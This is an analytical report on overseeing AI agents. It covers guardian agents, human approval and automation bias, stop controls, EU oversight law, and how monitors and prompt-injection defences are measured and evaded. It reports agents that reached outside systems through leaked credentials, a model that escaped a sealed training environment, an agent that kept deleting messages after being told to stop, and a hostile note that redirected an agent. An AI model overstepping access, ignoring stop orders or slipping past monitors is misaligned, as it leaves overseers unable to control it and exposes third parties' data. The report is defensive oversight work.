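On 1 May, CISA (2026) and its partners, including Britain's NCSC, released their joint guidance, *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*. Its main instruction, as quoted by TinyFish, is to assume that agents "may behave unexpectedly" until security practices and tests mature. This advice is about limiting damage, so it complements separation of duties, which makes a bad action harder to complete but no easier to undo.

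In October, CERT-In, India's national cybersecurity response team, issued an advisory after several AI companies told it that their models had reached the live systems of Indian organisations during research and testing. The agents used credentials that the organisations had left exposed, and they read business records, including personal data. According to Ravindran and Joshi, none of the affected organisations appears to have noticed. CERT-In now wants developers and evaluators to isolate their tests from the network and to stop a run automatically if an agent touches someone else's system.

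This approach makes sense where victims can't protect themselves by monitoring. It also leaves a gap, because India requires the victim organisation to report a cyber incident within six hours of noticing it, and in these cases the victims noticed nothing. Ravindran and Joshi want to extend the duty to any company whose model reaches an outside system. They also want the government to build its own capacity to test developers' claims and investigate incidents, so that it does not depend on the companies' good faith.

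The United States has moved towards the first of these ideas. In October President Trump's new AI task force told companies to disclose incidents involving their models immediately or face unspecified consequences. For the victims, CERT-In's advice from May still applies. Its blueprint urged organisations to look continuously for exposed services and weak credentials instead of relying on occasional assessments (CERT-In, 2026). The agents that reached Indian systems got in through such weaknesses.

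Some people who run or supply government systems have reached similar conclusions. At an October conference reported by MeriTalk, Felipe Fernandez of Fortinet Federal, a security vendor, recommended splitting a job among several agents, giving each only the privileges its part requires, and placing the controls outside all of them.

### Delay, complexity and blurred responsibility

Each extra role delays the repair. If an agent finds the exposed invoices at six on a Friday evening and the person who authorises repairs returns at nine on Monday, the invoices stay public for another 63 hours. Dividing the duties would then have done more harm than a hasty repair.

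The shop can avoid this by authorising one emergency action in advance. The executing program could close the whole storage area as soon as the guardian confirms that invoices are exposed, and leave the more precise repair for Monday. The website would lose its photos for the weekend, but the shop could restore them quickly. An attacker who faked the fault could also take the photos offline, but that would do much less harm than a leak of customer records.

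Rules that ignore delay tend to fail. Nash and Poland point out that at lunchtime only one person with the right permission may be in the office, and he may already have done an earlier step on the same item. If the rules stop him, staff will break them, for example by borrowing a colleague's password. This is worse than having no rule, because the record then names the wrong person. They suggest letting another authorised employee repeat the earlier step and take responsibility for it, much like crossing out one signature and adding another. The first employee can then do the later step. Agents make this easier, since a company can have a fresh copy of an agent repeat a check at any hour.

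Complexity is harder to avoid. Chris Hughes of Zenity, writing in SC Media, warns that each layer of oversight gives attackers another target, slows the system down and adds ways for one failure to set off others. Six roles need six sets of credentials, which somebody has to renew, and revoke if they leak. Agents with slightly different aims can also pass a task back and forth endlessly. Kovrr notes that this looks like a slow computer rather than a security problem, so people may report it to the wrong team. Limits on time and the number of handovers would be a simple way to stop these loops.

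A small company can't staff six roles for every repair, and Saltzer and Schroeder asked for two keys only "where feasible". They treated their principles as warnings, so a design that breaks one deserves a careful look but is not automatically wrong. One guardian could reasonably both judge and authorise a change that the company can easily reverse. Giving the executing program any control over the log or the policy is much harder to justify, because a single break-in could then do lasting damage and conceal it.

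Dividing a task also divides responsibility for mistakes. If the repair closes the photos by mistake, the proposing agent drafted it, the guardian passed it, somebody authorised it and a program carried it out exactly as written. Kovrr argues that once five agents have handled a task, each changing it slightly, nobody can say which decision caused the result without a record of every handover. Signed messages help to build that record, but even a complete record doesn't settle who should answer for the mistake, and many companies have not decided. Pez Nikpour of the consultancy Slalom told Alspach that businesses are expanding their use of agents without always determining who owns them.

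At the institutions that used the RGL250, clerks typed in the payment details without logging on, and the officers who approved a payment were accountable for everything in it, including the clerks' typing. The shop could likewise make one named employee accountable for every change to its storage, whichever agents prepared it. That employee would need the time and knowledge to check the agents' work, and the authority to reject it.

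## What human approval adds and where it fails

The employee responsible for an agent's work can oversee it in four ways. She can approve every action before it happens, approve only the serious ones, watch the agent and stop it if necessary, or set its limits in advance and answer for the results. People call all of these "keeping a human in the loop", but each requires different information, time and authority.

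### Four roles for people

| Role | What the person must see | Time to decide | Authority needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving every action | The exact action and what it would change | Seconds, because the agent is waiting | To refuse that action |
| Approving serious actions | The effect, the steps that led to it and whether anyone can undo it | Minutes or hours | To refuse, or to demand a different plan |
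| Supervising | What all the agents are doing now, and any alarms | Less time than the harm takes | To stop an agent without asking anyone |
| Setting policy and answering for results | Records of incidents, mistakes and refusals | Days or weeks | To change what agents may do, or withdraw them |

Most products ask a person to approve every action, or something close to that. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) looked at how 15 agent systems ask for permission, and most of them ask about single commands or calls. Devin, a coding agent, instead asks once about its plan and again about the finished code. If the online shop's agent planned to fix the discount and then delete some old files, the programmer could remove the deletion from the plan before any work began.

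If people are to approve only serious actions, a company needs a way to identify them. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which software blocks forbidden actions, allows low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person. The software sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone could undo it. Some people make this division themselves. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who uses automatic approval for all his own coding but goes back to checking each action when the work involves other teams.

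A supervisor has the least time to respond. If an agent acts every five seconds and the supervisor takes ten minutes to notice and understand an alarm, the agent takes another 120 actions in the meantime. Supervision therefore works much better if the alarm pauses the agent and the supervisor decides whether to restart it.

### What a 93% approval rate shows

Anthropic reported in its engineering post on auto mode that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. It linked this to approval fatigue, in which people who get too many requests stop paying attention to what they approve. In August 2026 Anthropic put the figure at 97%.

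Neither number proves that users are careless, because most requests may deserve approval. If seven requests in 100 are harmful, a perfect reviewer refuses those seven and approves 93%. A careless reviewer who refuses seven at random has the same approval rate but will usually catch at most one harmful request. Only a test with requests known to be harmful can distinguish the two reviewers.

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they are shown, against 3% of single requests, which suggests that they look harder at plans. But a plan also gives people more to disagree with, including matters of taste. Users' settings are better evidence of how much they review. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts, so nobody is reviewing requests in those sessions.

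Anthropic also tested whether people review permission prompts carefully or approve them out of habit. It hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. The decline looks like fatigue, but fatigue cannot explain why about five in six testers approved the command early on.

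The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so a programmer guarding her own live database would probably do better. Anthropic was also arguing for its automatic reviewer, but it says auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviews every action carefully, and it still advises people to check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

By the same figures, these testers would have added little as a second guard. The automatic reviewer missed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of those. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the reviewer's, the testers would have refused about 16. Requiring both to approve would have cut the miss rate from 11.0% to 10.4%, but it would have interrupted the person at every prompt.

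*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains. People who report incidents are not typical users, so these counts are weak evidence of how often approval fails.

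### What the reviewer sees

Better information helps but doesn't solve the problem. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one case, the user had asked an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A hostile note led the agent to copy the raw invoices into a report, which it then asked to send to the auditor. The recipient and the tool were both permitted, so nothing in the request itself looked wrong.

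Each volunteer used one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with their combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

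Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The statement of combined effect saved time and seemed to reduce harmful approvals further, but with 20 people in each group, the difference between the last two rows could be chance. Even with the best prompt, the volunteers approved about one harmful request in four. People would probably be less alert in real use, where harmful requests are much rarer than the one in two these volunteers saw.

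### When people defer to the machine

A guardian agent can advise the person who decides, but this introduces another weakness, automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it.

The most relevant experiment is a randomised trial of a Microsoft agent that sorts suspicious emails. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) had 167 professional security analysts judge 25 emails each. One group saw the agent's verdict and a short reason for it, and a control group saw neither. The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono replaced some of its verdicts with wrong ones. When a malicious email was wrongly labelled harmless, analysts who saw the verdict missed the attack 46% of the time, against 17% for the control group. When a harmless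 email was wrongly labelled malicious, they were not clearly more likely than the control group to misjudge it.

A company that has a person check the emails its guardian has passed can let more malicious ones through if that person sees the guardian's verdict. If the guardian misses 20% of malicious emails and the person, without seeing the verdict, misses 17% of those, 3.4% get past both. If the person sees the verdict and misses 46%, 9.2% get past both. The company could hide the verdict until the person has decided, but it would lose a benefit. Analysts who saw correct verdicts of "harmless" cleared 86% of those emails, compared with 65% in the control group.

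Bono, who works for Microsoft, draws the opposite lesson. Analysts mostly agree when the agent calls an email harmless, so he recommends that they skip those emails, as the product already has them do. Skipping them saves a great deal of time, but it also means that no analyst sees the attacks the agent misses.

Studies in other fields found smaller effects, especially among people with relevant training. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that cadets at the US military academy at West Point followed wrong AI advice on easy identification tasks an estimated 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the general public. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, they abandoned a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one. In another 29, the AI's advice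 corrected their mistake.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) helps explain why the results vary. Nine of the studies it collected found automation bias and four did not. Those four all tested experts on tasks like their own, while many of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the answer. Anthropic's results may also depend on who its testers were.

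### Setting rules in advance

If people approve too readily in the moment, having them decide beforehand might help. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond the assistant's task.

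One group approved or rejected every action and blocked 60% of the overreach. Another group did so only for the ten actions that a model referred to them, which included all seven cases of overreach, and blocked 54%. The third group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. It blocked only about 40%.

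The rule-writers chose "ask" 81% of the time, which postponed most decisions. They then approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel protected, but the study cannot show this. Some approvals were reasonable. Of the people who had to approve each action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many users would consider helpful. Yan also assigned some later participants directly to the rule-writing group, so assignment was not fully random.

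The result is still a warning for anyone setting policy. A rule settles in advance whether an agent may do something only if the rule is "allow" or "never". The shop could forbid its bug-fixing agent to delete customer records, and no tired employee would have to decide later.

### The dispute over keeping people involved

At the October conference reported by MeriTalk, American officials disagreed about how far to keep humans involved. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, said a human "has always to be in the loop". Rudolf Rojas of the Agriculture Department doubted that agencies could keep a person involved at every step, given staff cuts and limited contract support. He would rather have tools do the work and report back, with restricted access and continuous monitoring.

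Rojas and Phogat may disagree less than they seem to. Rojas is right to object to approving every action, which takes the most staff and, in Anthropic's test, caught only about one dangerous command in seven. Phogat's demand is reasonable if he means that a person should approve serious actions and be accountable for the rest. But Rojas's alternative also needs staff who read the reports and are free to respond to an alarm, and an agency that cannot spare people to approve commands may not have enough supervisors either.

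Gartner would use guardian agents to reduce the number of things people have to review, so that they can oversee more. The arithmetic supports this for serious actions. In OpenAI's illustration, Codex's reviewer refused seven of the 10,000 actions. At that rate, the shop's 50 agents, each taking 1,000 actions a day, would produce 35 refusals a day. A person who spent 33 seconds on each would finish in about 20 minutes.

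That person would see only the actions the guardian had doubts about. She would never see a harmful action that the guardian wrongly approved, and if she did check its approvals, Bono's trial suggests that she would often agree with them. Guardians therefore make human approval practical, but they don't make it a good check on the guardian. They also can't take over a person's accountability for results.

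The AI Now Institute argues against relying on human reviewers because it expects automation bias and "prompt fatigue" to prevent developers from intervening meaningfully when they are short of time. This argument applies well when people must approve every action, or supervise an agent that can do its damage in seconds. It applies less to a serious action that can wait an hour, and hardly at all to policy that people set over several days.

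In the tumour cell study, time pressure did not make experts defer to wrong advice more often, but it seemed to make their errors larger. AI Now is still right that approval cannot make an unsafe design safe. A company that lets an agent run any command on a live server and relies on an employee to refuse the bad ones should expect the employee to miss some.

### What makes an approval meaningful

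Approval is most useful when a person receives few requests and each one matters. The decline in Anthropic's test supports this, although reducing the number of requests may not be enough. In Yan's study, people who received 10 requests blocked no more overreach than those who received 18. Both groups spent only about two minutes on their decisions, so the study provides little evidence about a full working day. Refusing should also take no more effort than approving. The *International AI Safety Report* cites an experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra work.

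An approval request should describe the action's effect in plain words, and the description should not come from the agent requesting permission. A hijacked agent could describe a theft of customer records as a routine backup. Hossain and colleagues instead built their descriptions from software that records what an agent did and where each file came from. This approach depends on the software being right, and in a separate test the software detected only 89.2% of 120 violations. When information is missing, the software reports the gap instead of assuming that the action is safe.

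The shop also has to know that the approval came from a person. Kevin Surace, chief executive of the security company TokenCore, told Global Security Mag that people should approve consequential actions with a fingerprint on a trusted device. He would not accept approval by email, by pop-up or from another agent, because an attacker or a hijacked agent could supply it. TokenCore has a commercial interest in this advice, but following it would stop an agent that works under a programmer's account from approving its own proposals. The fingerprint would still not show whether the person understood the change.

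If nobody answers an approval request, the action should not go ahead. Approving requests automatically after ten minutes gives an attacker a reason to act at night, when reviewers are less likely to respond. The exception is an emergency action that a person has authorised in advance, such as closing the shop's storage when customers' invoices are exposed.

### A stop control that works

Telling an agent to stop may not stop it. Yan recalls a safety researcher who instructed an agent to confirm before acting, but the agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and continued after she told it to stop. An order to stop is more text for the model to process, and the model may misinterpret it or fail to follow it.

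A reliable way to stop an agent therefore works outside the model. Ordinary software can end the agent's programs, cancel its credentials and cut its connection to the model. Felipe Fernandez of Fortinet Federal told the conference that the employees responsible for an agent need such a "kill switch". The same employees should be able to stop a guardian, and no agent should be able to delay or reverse an order to stop.

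Stopping an agent can also do harm. If the shop's agent is moving orders from an old database to a new one, a sudden halt could leave some orders in both databases and others in neither. The stop procedure has to finish or undo the step in progress, or at least record where it was interrupted.

The shop has to rehearse all this to find out whether it works. A drill on a copy of the website could count the actions the agent takes after the alarm. It would also show whether programs the agent started keep running after it stops, and whether the person on duty at three in the morning has the right password. That person should not need a manager's permission to stop an agent, because a mistaken stop usually does much less harm than an hour's hesitation during an attack.

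### The oversight duty in European law

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, education and access to essential services. Under *Article 14*, developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, monitor them, disregard or reverse their output, and interrupt them with a stop button or similar procedure that brings them to "a halt in a safe state".

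The article requires oversight in proportion to the risk and to how independently the system works, so a person need not approve every action. Supervision, or approval of serious actions only, may be enough. The strictest rule covers systems that identify people remotely from features such as their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. A guardian agent could help with oversight but could not replace human overseers, because the article requires "natural persons".

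None of this applies yet. The duty was due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed it to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), attributes the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national bodies to check compliance.

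Many security agents will probably fall outside the duty even then. The Act treats safety components of critical infrastructure as high-risk, but *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure* excludes components meant solely for cybersecurity. A security agent that only protects a power company's computers would probably not count as high-risk on that ground, although an agent that screens the company's job applicants would be high-risk.

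Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act concentrates on developers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Bono's trial supports this criticism. He warned analysts that about one in 20 of the agent's "harmless" verdicts would be wrong, and they still missed nearly half of the attacks it had mislabelled.

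## Measuring whether a guardian agent can be relied on

Bono planted the agent's mistakes himself, so he could warn his analysts how often it would be wrong. A company that buys a guardian agent has to test it to find its error rate. No single score is enough, and five measurements matter most.

| Measurement | What to record | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | The share of harmful actions the guardian lets through | It covers only the harmful actions that somebody knows about |
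| False alarm rate | The share of harmless actions it stops or flags | A low rate can still mean thousands of alarms a day |
| Time to stop | The time from the harmful action until the agent can do nothing more | Suppliers may start the clock later, at the alarm or the order to stop |
| Damage before the stop | Records copied, money moved and hours needed to restore the system | A mild test case says little about a severe one |
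| Resistance to an adaptive attacker | How often attacks succeed after the attacker has revised them against this guardian | The result depends on the attacker's skill and number of attempts |

A guardian that refused every action would never miss a harmful one, so a test has to measure more than misses. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a test for safeguards that check an agent's actions from outside the model. Besides misses, it would record how much of its normal work the agent still completes, how often someone has to approve an action, and how much computing the check needs. The amount of computing can be substantial. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing as the monitored models use to produce their output.

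### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a large company's agents take one million actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. Its guardian misses 5% of harmful actions and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless ones. Each day, on average, it catches 9.5 harmful actions and raises about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in 1,000 is real.

A 1% false alarm rate means that 1% of harmless actions trigger an alarm, not that 99% of alarms are real. Harmless actions outnumber harmful ones here by about 100,000 to one, so nearly all alarms are false. If each alarm takes 33 seconds to review, the company needs 13 people working seven hours a day to find fewer than 10 real cases.

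A guardian that caught every harmful action would barely change this, since the 10,000 false alarms would remain. For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000. Even the 0.4% rate that Anthropic published for Claude Code would produce about 4,000 false alarms a day. Overall accuracy is also a poor measure, because a guardian that never raised an alarm would judge 99.999% of these actions correctly. A supplier's claim of 99% accuracy is therefore almost no evidence that its guardian can be relied on.

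A second check can reduce the number of alarms. If a slower guardian with the same error rates reviewed only the flagged actions, and its mistakes were unrelated to the first guardian's, it would pass on about 100 false alarms and nine real ones, which one person could review in an hour. But it would also discard some real alarms, raising the overall miss rate from 5% to nearly 10%.

OpenAI's monitoring works in this way, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. Small classifiers read a model's internal activity and flag anything that might be worrying, which produces many false alarms. An AI reviewer then reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If the reviewer also flags the activity, an investigative agent reconstructs what happened. For sensitive work, OpenAI adds a fourth layer, which compares the agent's transcript with network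 records before deciding whether to alert a person. The most sensitive activity goes straight to the AI reviewer.

### Finding the misses

False alarms are fairly easy to count, because each one reaches somebody who can recognise it. A miss raises no alarm, so the company has to search for it.

One way to find a guardian's mistakes is to review a random sample of the actions it passed. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI sends its AI reviewer 5% of the activity its classifiers do not flag. Sampling works well for common mistakes but poorly for rare ones. The guardian in the example misses one harmful action every two days, so a 5% sample would contain a miss only about once every 40 days. Even then, the AI reviewer might not recognise it, because two models often overlook the same things.

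The other way is for testers to plant actions they know are harmful, or to replay old incidents. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists recorded incidents and simulated attacks among its tests, along with red-teaming and audits of current activity. In a replay of the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's new monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

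OpenAI ran that replay itself, and no independent check has been published. A replay is also limited, whoever runs it, because the recorded agents cannot react to the guardian. In July, OpenAI replayed a small set of other incidents with a monitor that can pause a session. The new safeguards caught considerably more than before, and the company judged everything they missed to be minor. This result is encouraging, but the test covered only failures that OpenAI already knew about.

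### How long a stop takes

In September 2026, an OpenAI model reached the internet from a supposedly sealed training environment. The company's monitors flagged the incident within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The model therefore had up to 18 minutes to act before human review began.

OpenAI has since built a faster way to carry out the final step. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a service OpenAI announced in November. Each research job receives an identification number. Before the model produces output for a job, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room that the job may continue. When a monitoring system orders a stop, Control Room marks the job as ended and the software refuses its later requests. This can take up to 35 seconds because the software briefly reuses Control Room's earlier answers to cope with the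 number of requests. If Control Room fails, every job stops.

Those 35 seconds start when the order arrives. Before that, OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring picks up something worrying, and staff have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. It is also moving towards checking its most sensitive activity at least every 30 minutes. If every step took its full limit, an agent could continue for about an hour and a half. (These limits come from separate announcements, and the September case moved much faster.)

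How much delay is acceptable depends on how much damage the agent can do before it is stopped. Suppose the online shop holds 20,000 customer records and a hijacked agent copies 100 a second. The agent has all of them in 200 seconds, so an alarm after 15 minutes saves none. If the agent can read only one record a minute, the same alarm saves more than 99.9% of them. The shop could gain more from limiting how fast agents can read records than from a quicker guardian. The shop can measure the damage directly by filling a copy of the database with invented customers and counting how many records the agent copies before it is stopped.

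Two recent cases show how widely the time taken to detect or contain an incident can vary. *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer* (Goli, 2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute noticed unusual data leaving a test system and contained the incident within an hour. Services Australia learned of the break-in to its Medicare portal 84 days after it happened.

### What a clean test proves

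If the shop tries 300 harmful actions on a guardian and the guardian stops them all, the shop can be 95% confident only that the miss rate is below about 1%. A guardian that misses 1% of harmful actions would still stop all 300 with a probability of 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

If a guardian agent misses nothing in n trials, the highest miss rate p still consistent with that result, at 95% confidence, is the solution to (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For large n, p is about 3 ÷ n. Showing that the miss rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a miss, and showing that it is below 0.01% takes about 30,000.

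The trials have to be independent. If the shop's 300 actions are ten attacks, each worded 30 ways, and the guardian treats every wording of an attack alike, the shop has run only ten trials. The miss rate could then be as high as 26%.

The rule also assumes that future harmful actions will resemble the ones in the test. This is often reasonable for an agent's own mistakes, but an attacker looks for exceptions. For example, a guardian might judge everything correctly except commands in one obscure programming language, which account for one test case in 10,000. It would pass the 300-trial test 97% of the time, but an attacker who discovered the gap would get through every time.

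By the same calculation, an attacker who makes 300 independent attempts against a guardian with a 1% miss rate has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

### Fixed and adaptive tests of guardrails

Ma and colleagues found in *AutoDojo* that attacks that adapt to a safeguard can succeed where fixed ones fail. Other studies from 2025 and 2026 found larger gaps between the results of tests with adaptive attacks and tests with fixed ones.

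*The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025) gives a clear example in MetaSecAlign, a model that its developers had trained to resist prompt injection. Only 2% of attacks in a fixed test succeeded against it, but the paper concluded that it gave essentially no protection against adaptive attackers. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested MetaSecAlign and several other safeguards using a small Qwen model. The safeguards with the best results on fixed attacks still let through up to 50% of adaptive ones.

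Other studies have found similar failures. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that researchers bypassed 12 safeguards in one earlier study and all eight they tested in another. It adds that adaptive tests of safeguards for web-browsing agents are still limited in scope.

Ordinary software did much better in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026). An AI attacker made more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets from nine set-ups, revising its approach over hundreds of rounds. Every safeguard that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defense that held was a filter in ordinary code, which checked each answer before the user saw it and leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

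Those attacks were not independent, because the attacker built new attempts on what it had learned from earlier ones. The formula, which would put the true leak rate below about 0.02%, therefore doesn't apply. Still, surviving an attacker that learns is in some ways stronger evidence than surviving one that doesn't. The filter also only had to check answers for a few known secrets, which is much easier than deciding whether an agent should delete a folder.

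Most of these studies tested safeguards for a working agent, not guardians with authority over other agents. Some used small or older models, and the attackers could make many attempts without consequences. A guardian in a real company might detect the early attempts and alert somebody, but an attacker can often buy the same guardian and practise on it privately. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses* tests this kind of attack. The attacker prepares hostile pages against one agent, then uses them on another without further practice.

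A supplier's own adaptive test doesn't prove that a guardian agent is reliable either. Ma and colleagues recall in *AutoDojo* that researchers broke thirteen defences for image-recognition systems in 2020, even though the designers had already tested those defences adaptively. People who build a safeguard have less reason to keep attacking it than outsiders do, and they tend to look for weaknesses they have already thought of. The Frontier Model Forum notes that many agent security problems have no standard benchmark or method of adversarial testing. Buyers therefore can't safely compare two suppliers' percentages. A useful result would state how many attempts the attacker had, what the attacker knew and how much ordinary work the agent completed.

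### Whether a guardian is worth having

Even with good measurements, a company deciding whether to use a guardian has to compare the harm the guardian prevents with the harm it might cause. Suppose the shop's agents take 20 harmful actions a year, each costing $50,000, and a guardian stops 80% of them. Its false stops cost $150,000 a year in lost work, and there is a 2% chance each year that an attacker hijacks it. A hijacking would cost $10 million if the guardian has narrow privileges and $40 million if it has wide ones.

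| Yearly effect | Narrow privileges | Wide privileges |
|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented | +$800,000 | +$800,000 |
| False stops | −$150,000 | −$150,000 |
| Average cost of a hijack | −$200,000 | −$800,000 |
| Net effect | +$450,000 | −$150,000 |

The guardian does the same work in both columns, but wider privileges turn a gain into a loss. The shop breaks even when a hijack costs $32.5 million. Wider privileges might also let the guardian stop more harm, but rarely enough to offset the loss. If it stopped 95% of harmful actions instead of 80%, the shop would only break even.

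The calculation leaves out the price of the guardian. If the shop spends $1 million a year on computing for its agents and monitoring adds 20%, the gain with narrow privileges falls from $450,000 to $250,000. The gain also depends on which controls the shop already has. If sandboxes and fixed rules have halved the number of harmful actions, the guardian prevents only $400,000 of harm, and the gain before paying for it is $50,000. A supplier will greatly overstate its guardian's value if it counts harmful actions that a cheaper control would have stopped anyway.

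The chance of a hijack is the least certain number and one of the most important. A guardian with narrow privileges stops being worthwhile if that chance exceeds 6.5% a year. The shop cannot learn the rate from experience, because even if it were 2% a year, the shop would have a 94% chance of seeing no hijack in three years. An adaptive test gives some idea of how hard the guardian is to fool, but not of how many attackers will try.

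A small chance of a huge loss can also have the same average as a regular small loss. A large company could absorb a $10 million loss once in 50 years, but the same loss might bankrupt the shop. In that case, the shop should require a larger expected gain or cut the guardian's privileges until the shop could survive the worst case.

### Relying on a guardian in stages

The shop can collect evidence at little risk by increasing the guardian's authority in steps. The table gives possible rules for the shop's 50 agents, which together take 50,000 actions a day. The numbers are illustrative.

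| Stage | Threshold for starting it | Evidence | Rollback rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe only: the guardian records verdicts that nobody acts on | It can read what it needs but change nothing | A test in which planted text tries to make it change something | Switch it off if it leaks data or alters a system |
| Recommend: staff see its verdicts and decide | It flags 95% of planted harmful actions and raises at most 40 alarms a day | Four weeks of verdicts, with staff checking a random sample | Return to observing if staff cannot review all the alarms for three days in a row |
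| Block reversibly: it can hold an action or pause an agent | No misses in 300 independent trials, and at most 25 harmless actions held a day | An adaptive test by outsiders, and a drill in lifting a mistaken hold | Return to recommending after a serious miss, or a hold that staff cannot lift in ten minutes |
| Act: it can cancel credentials or restore files, from a fixed list | The decision sum stays positive with its new privileges | A drill in which testers control the guardian and staff try to stop it | Return to blocking after any action outside the list, or when the model changes |

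Observation alone works well for measuring false alarms, but it captures too few harmful actions to measure misses well. With 20 harmful actions a year, the shop would see only one or two in four weeks and would need 15 years to see 300, so planted actions have to make up the rest.

Results from one stage also don't carry over completely to the next. While the guardian only observes, agents and attackers behave as if it were absent. Once it starts blocking actions, a blocked agent may try another route, and an attacker can learn from each refusal. The shop therefore has to test the guardian again with blocking turned on.

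OpenAI applies a similar principle to its models. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research in closed environments, use by employees, and release to the public. A model needs a safety review to move to the next stage. During research the company relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring, because it cannot yet depend on the model to behave well.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company also paused access to a model built for long tasks after it failed, during limited use by employees, in ways that earlier tests had not captured. The company built new tests and monitoring from those failures, then restored limited access. The monitor can pause a session, and the user can resume the work after a false alarm, an arrangement close to the shop's third stage.

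In a column for SC Media, Ziv Karliner, who heads the security vendor Pillar Security, recommends requiring such evidence before deploying an agent and before any later expansion of its powers. He would repeat the tests whenever models, tools, integrations or permissions change materially. This requires a lot of testing when suppliers update their models every few weeks, but without it the shop would be relying on tests of a version of the guardian it no longer uses.

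On the figures above, each month that the guardian only observes costs the shop about $54,000 in missed savings, after allowing for false stops. A company already suffering frequent losses might reasonably move to reversible blocking sooner, but it has much less reason to hurry the last stage, where a mistake can do the most damage.

### Safety cases

Someone has to decide whether these results justify the next stage. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The argument starts with a claim, breaks it into smaller ones and gives evidence for each.

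For its third stage, the shop might claim that the guardian can safely hold the bug-fixing agent's actions even if an attacker controls the guardian. This would depend on three smaller claims: the guardian can't release anything that the written policy forbids, staff can lift a hold within ten minutes, and no hold can leave an order half finished. The shop can test each one. It also has to state the remaining risk, such as an attacker pausing repairs on the busiest day of the year.

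On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring companies to produce structured safety documents before continuing any training run that uses reinforcement learning on a frontier model. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power.

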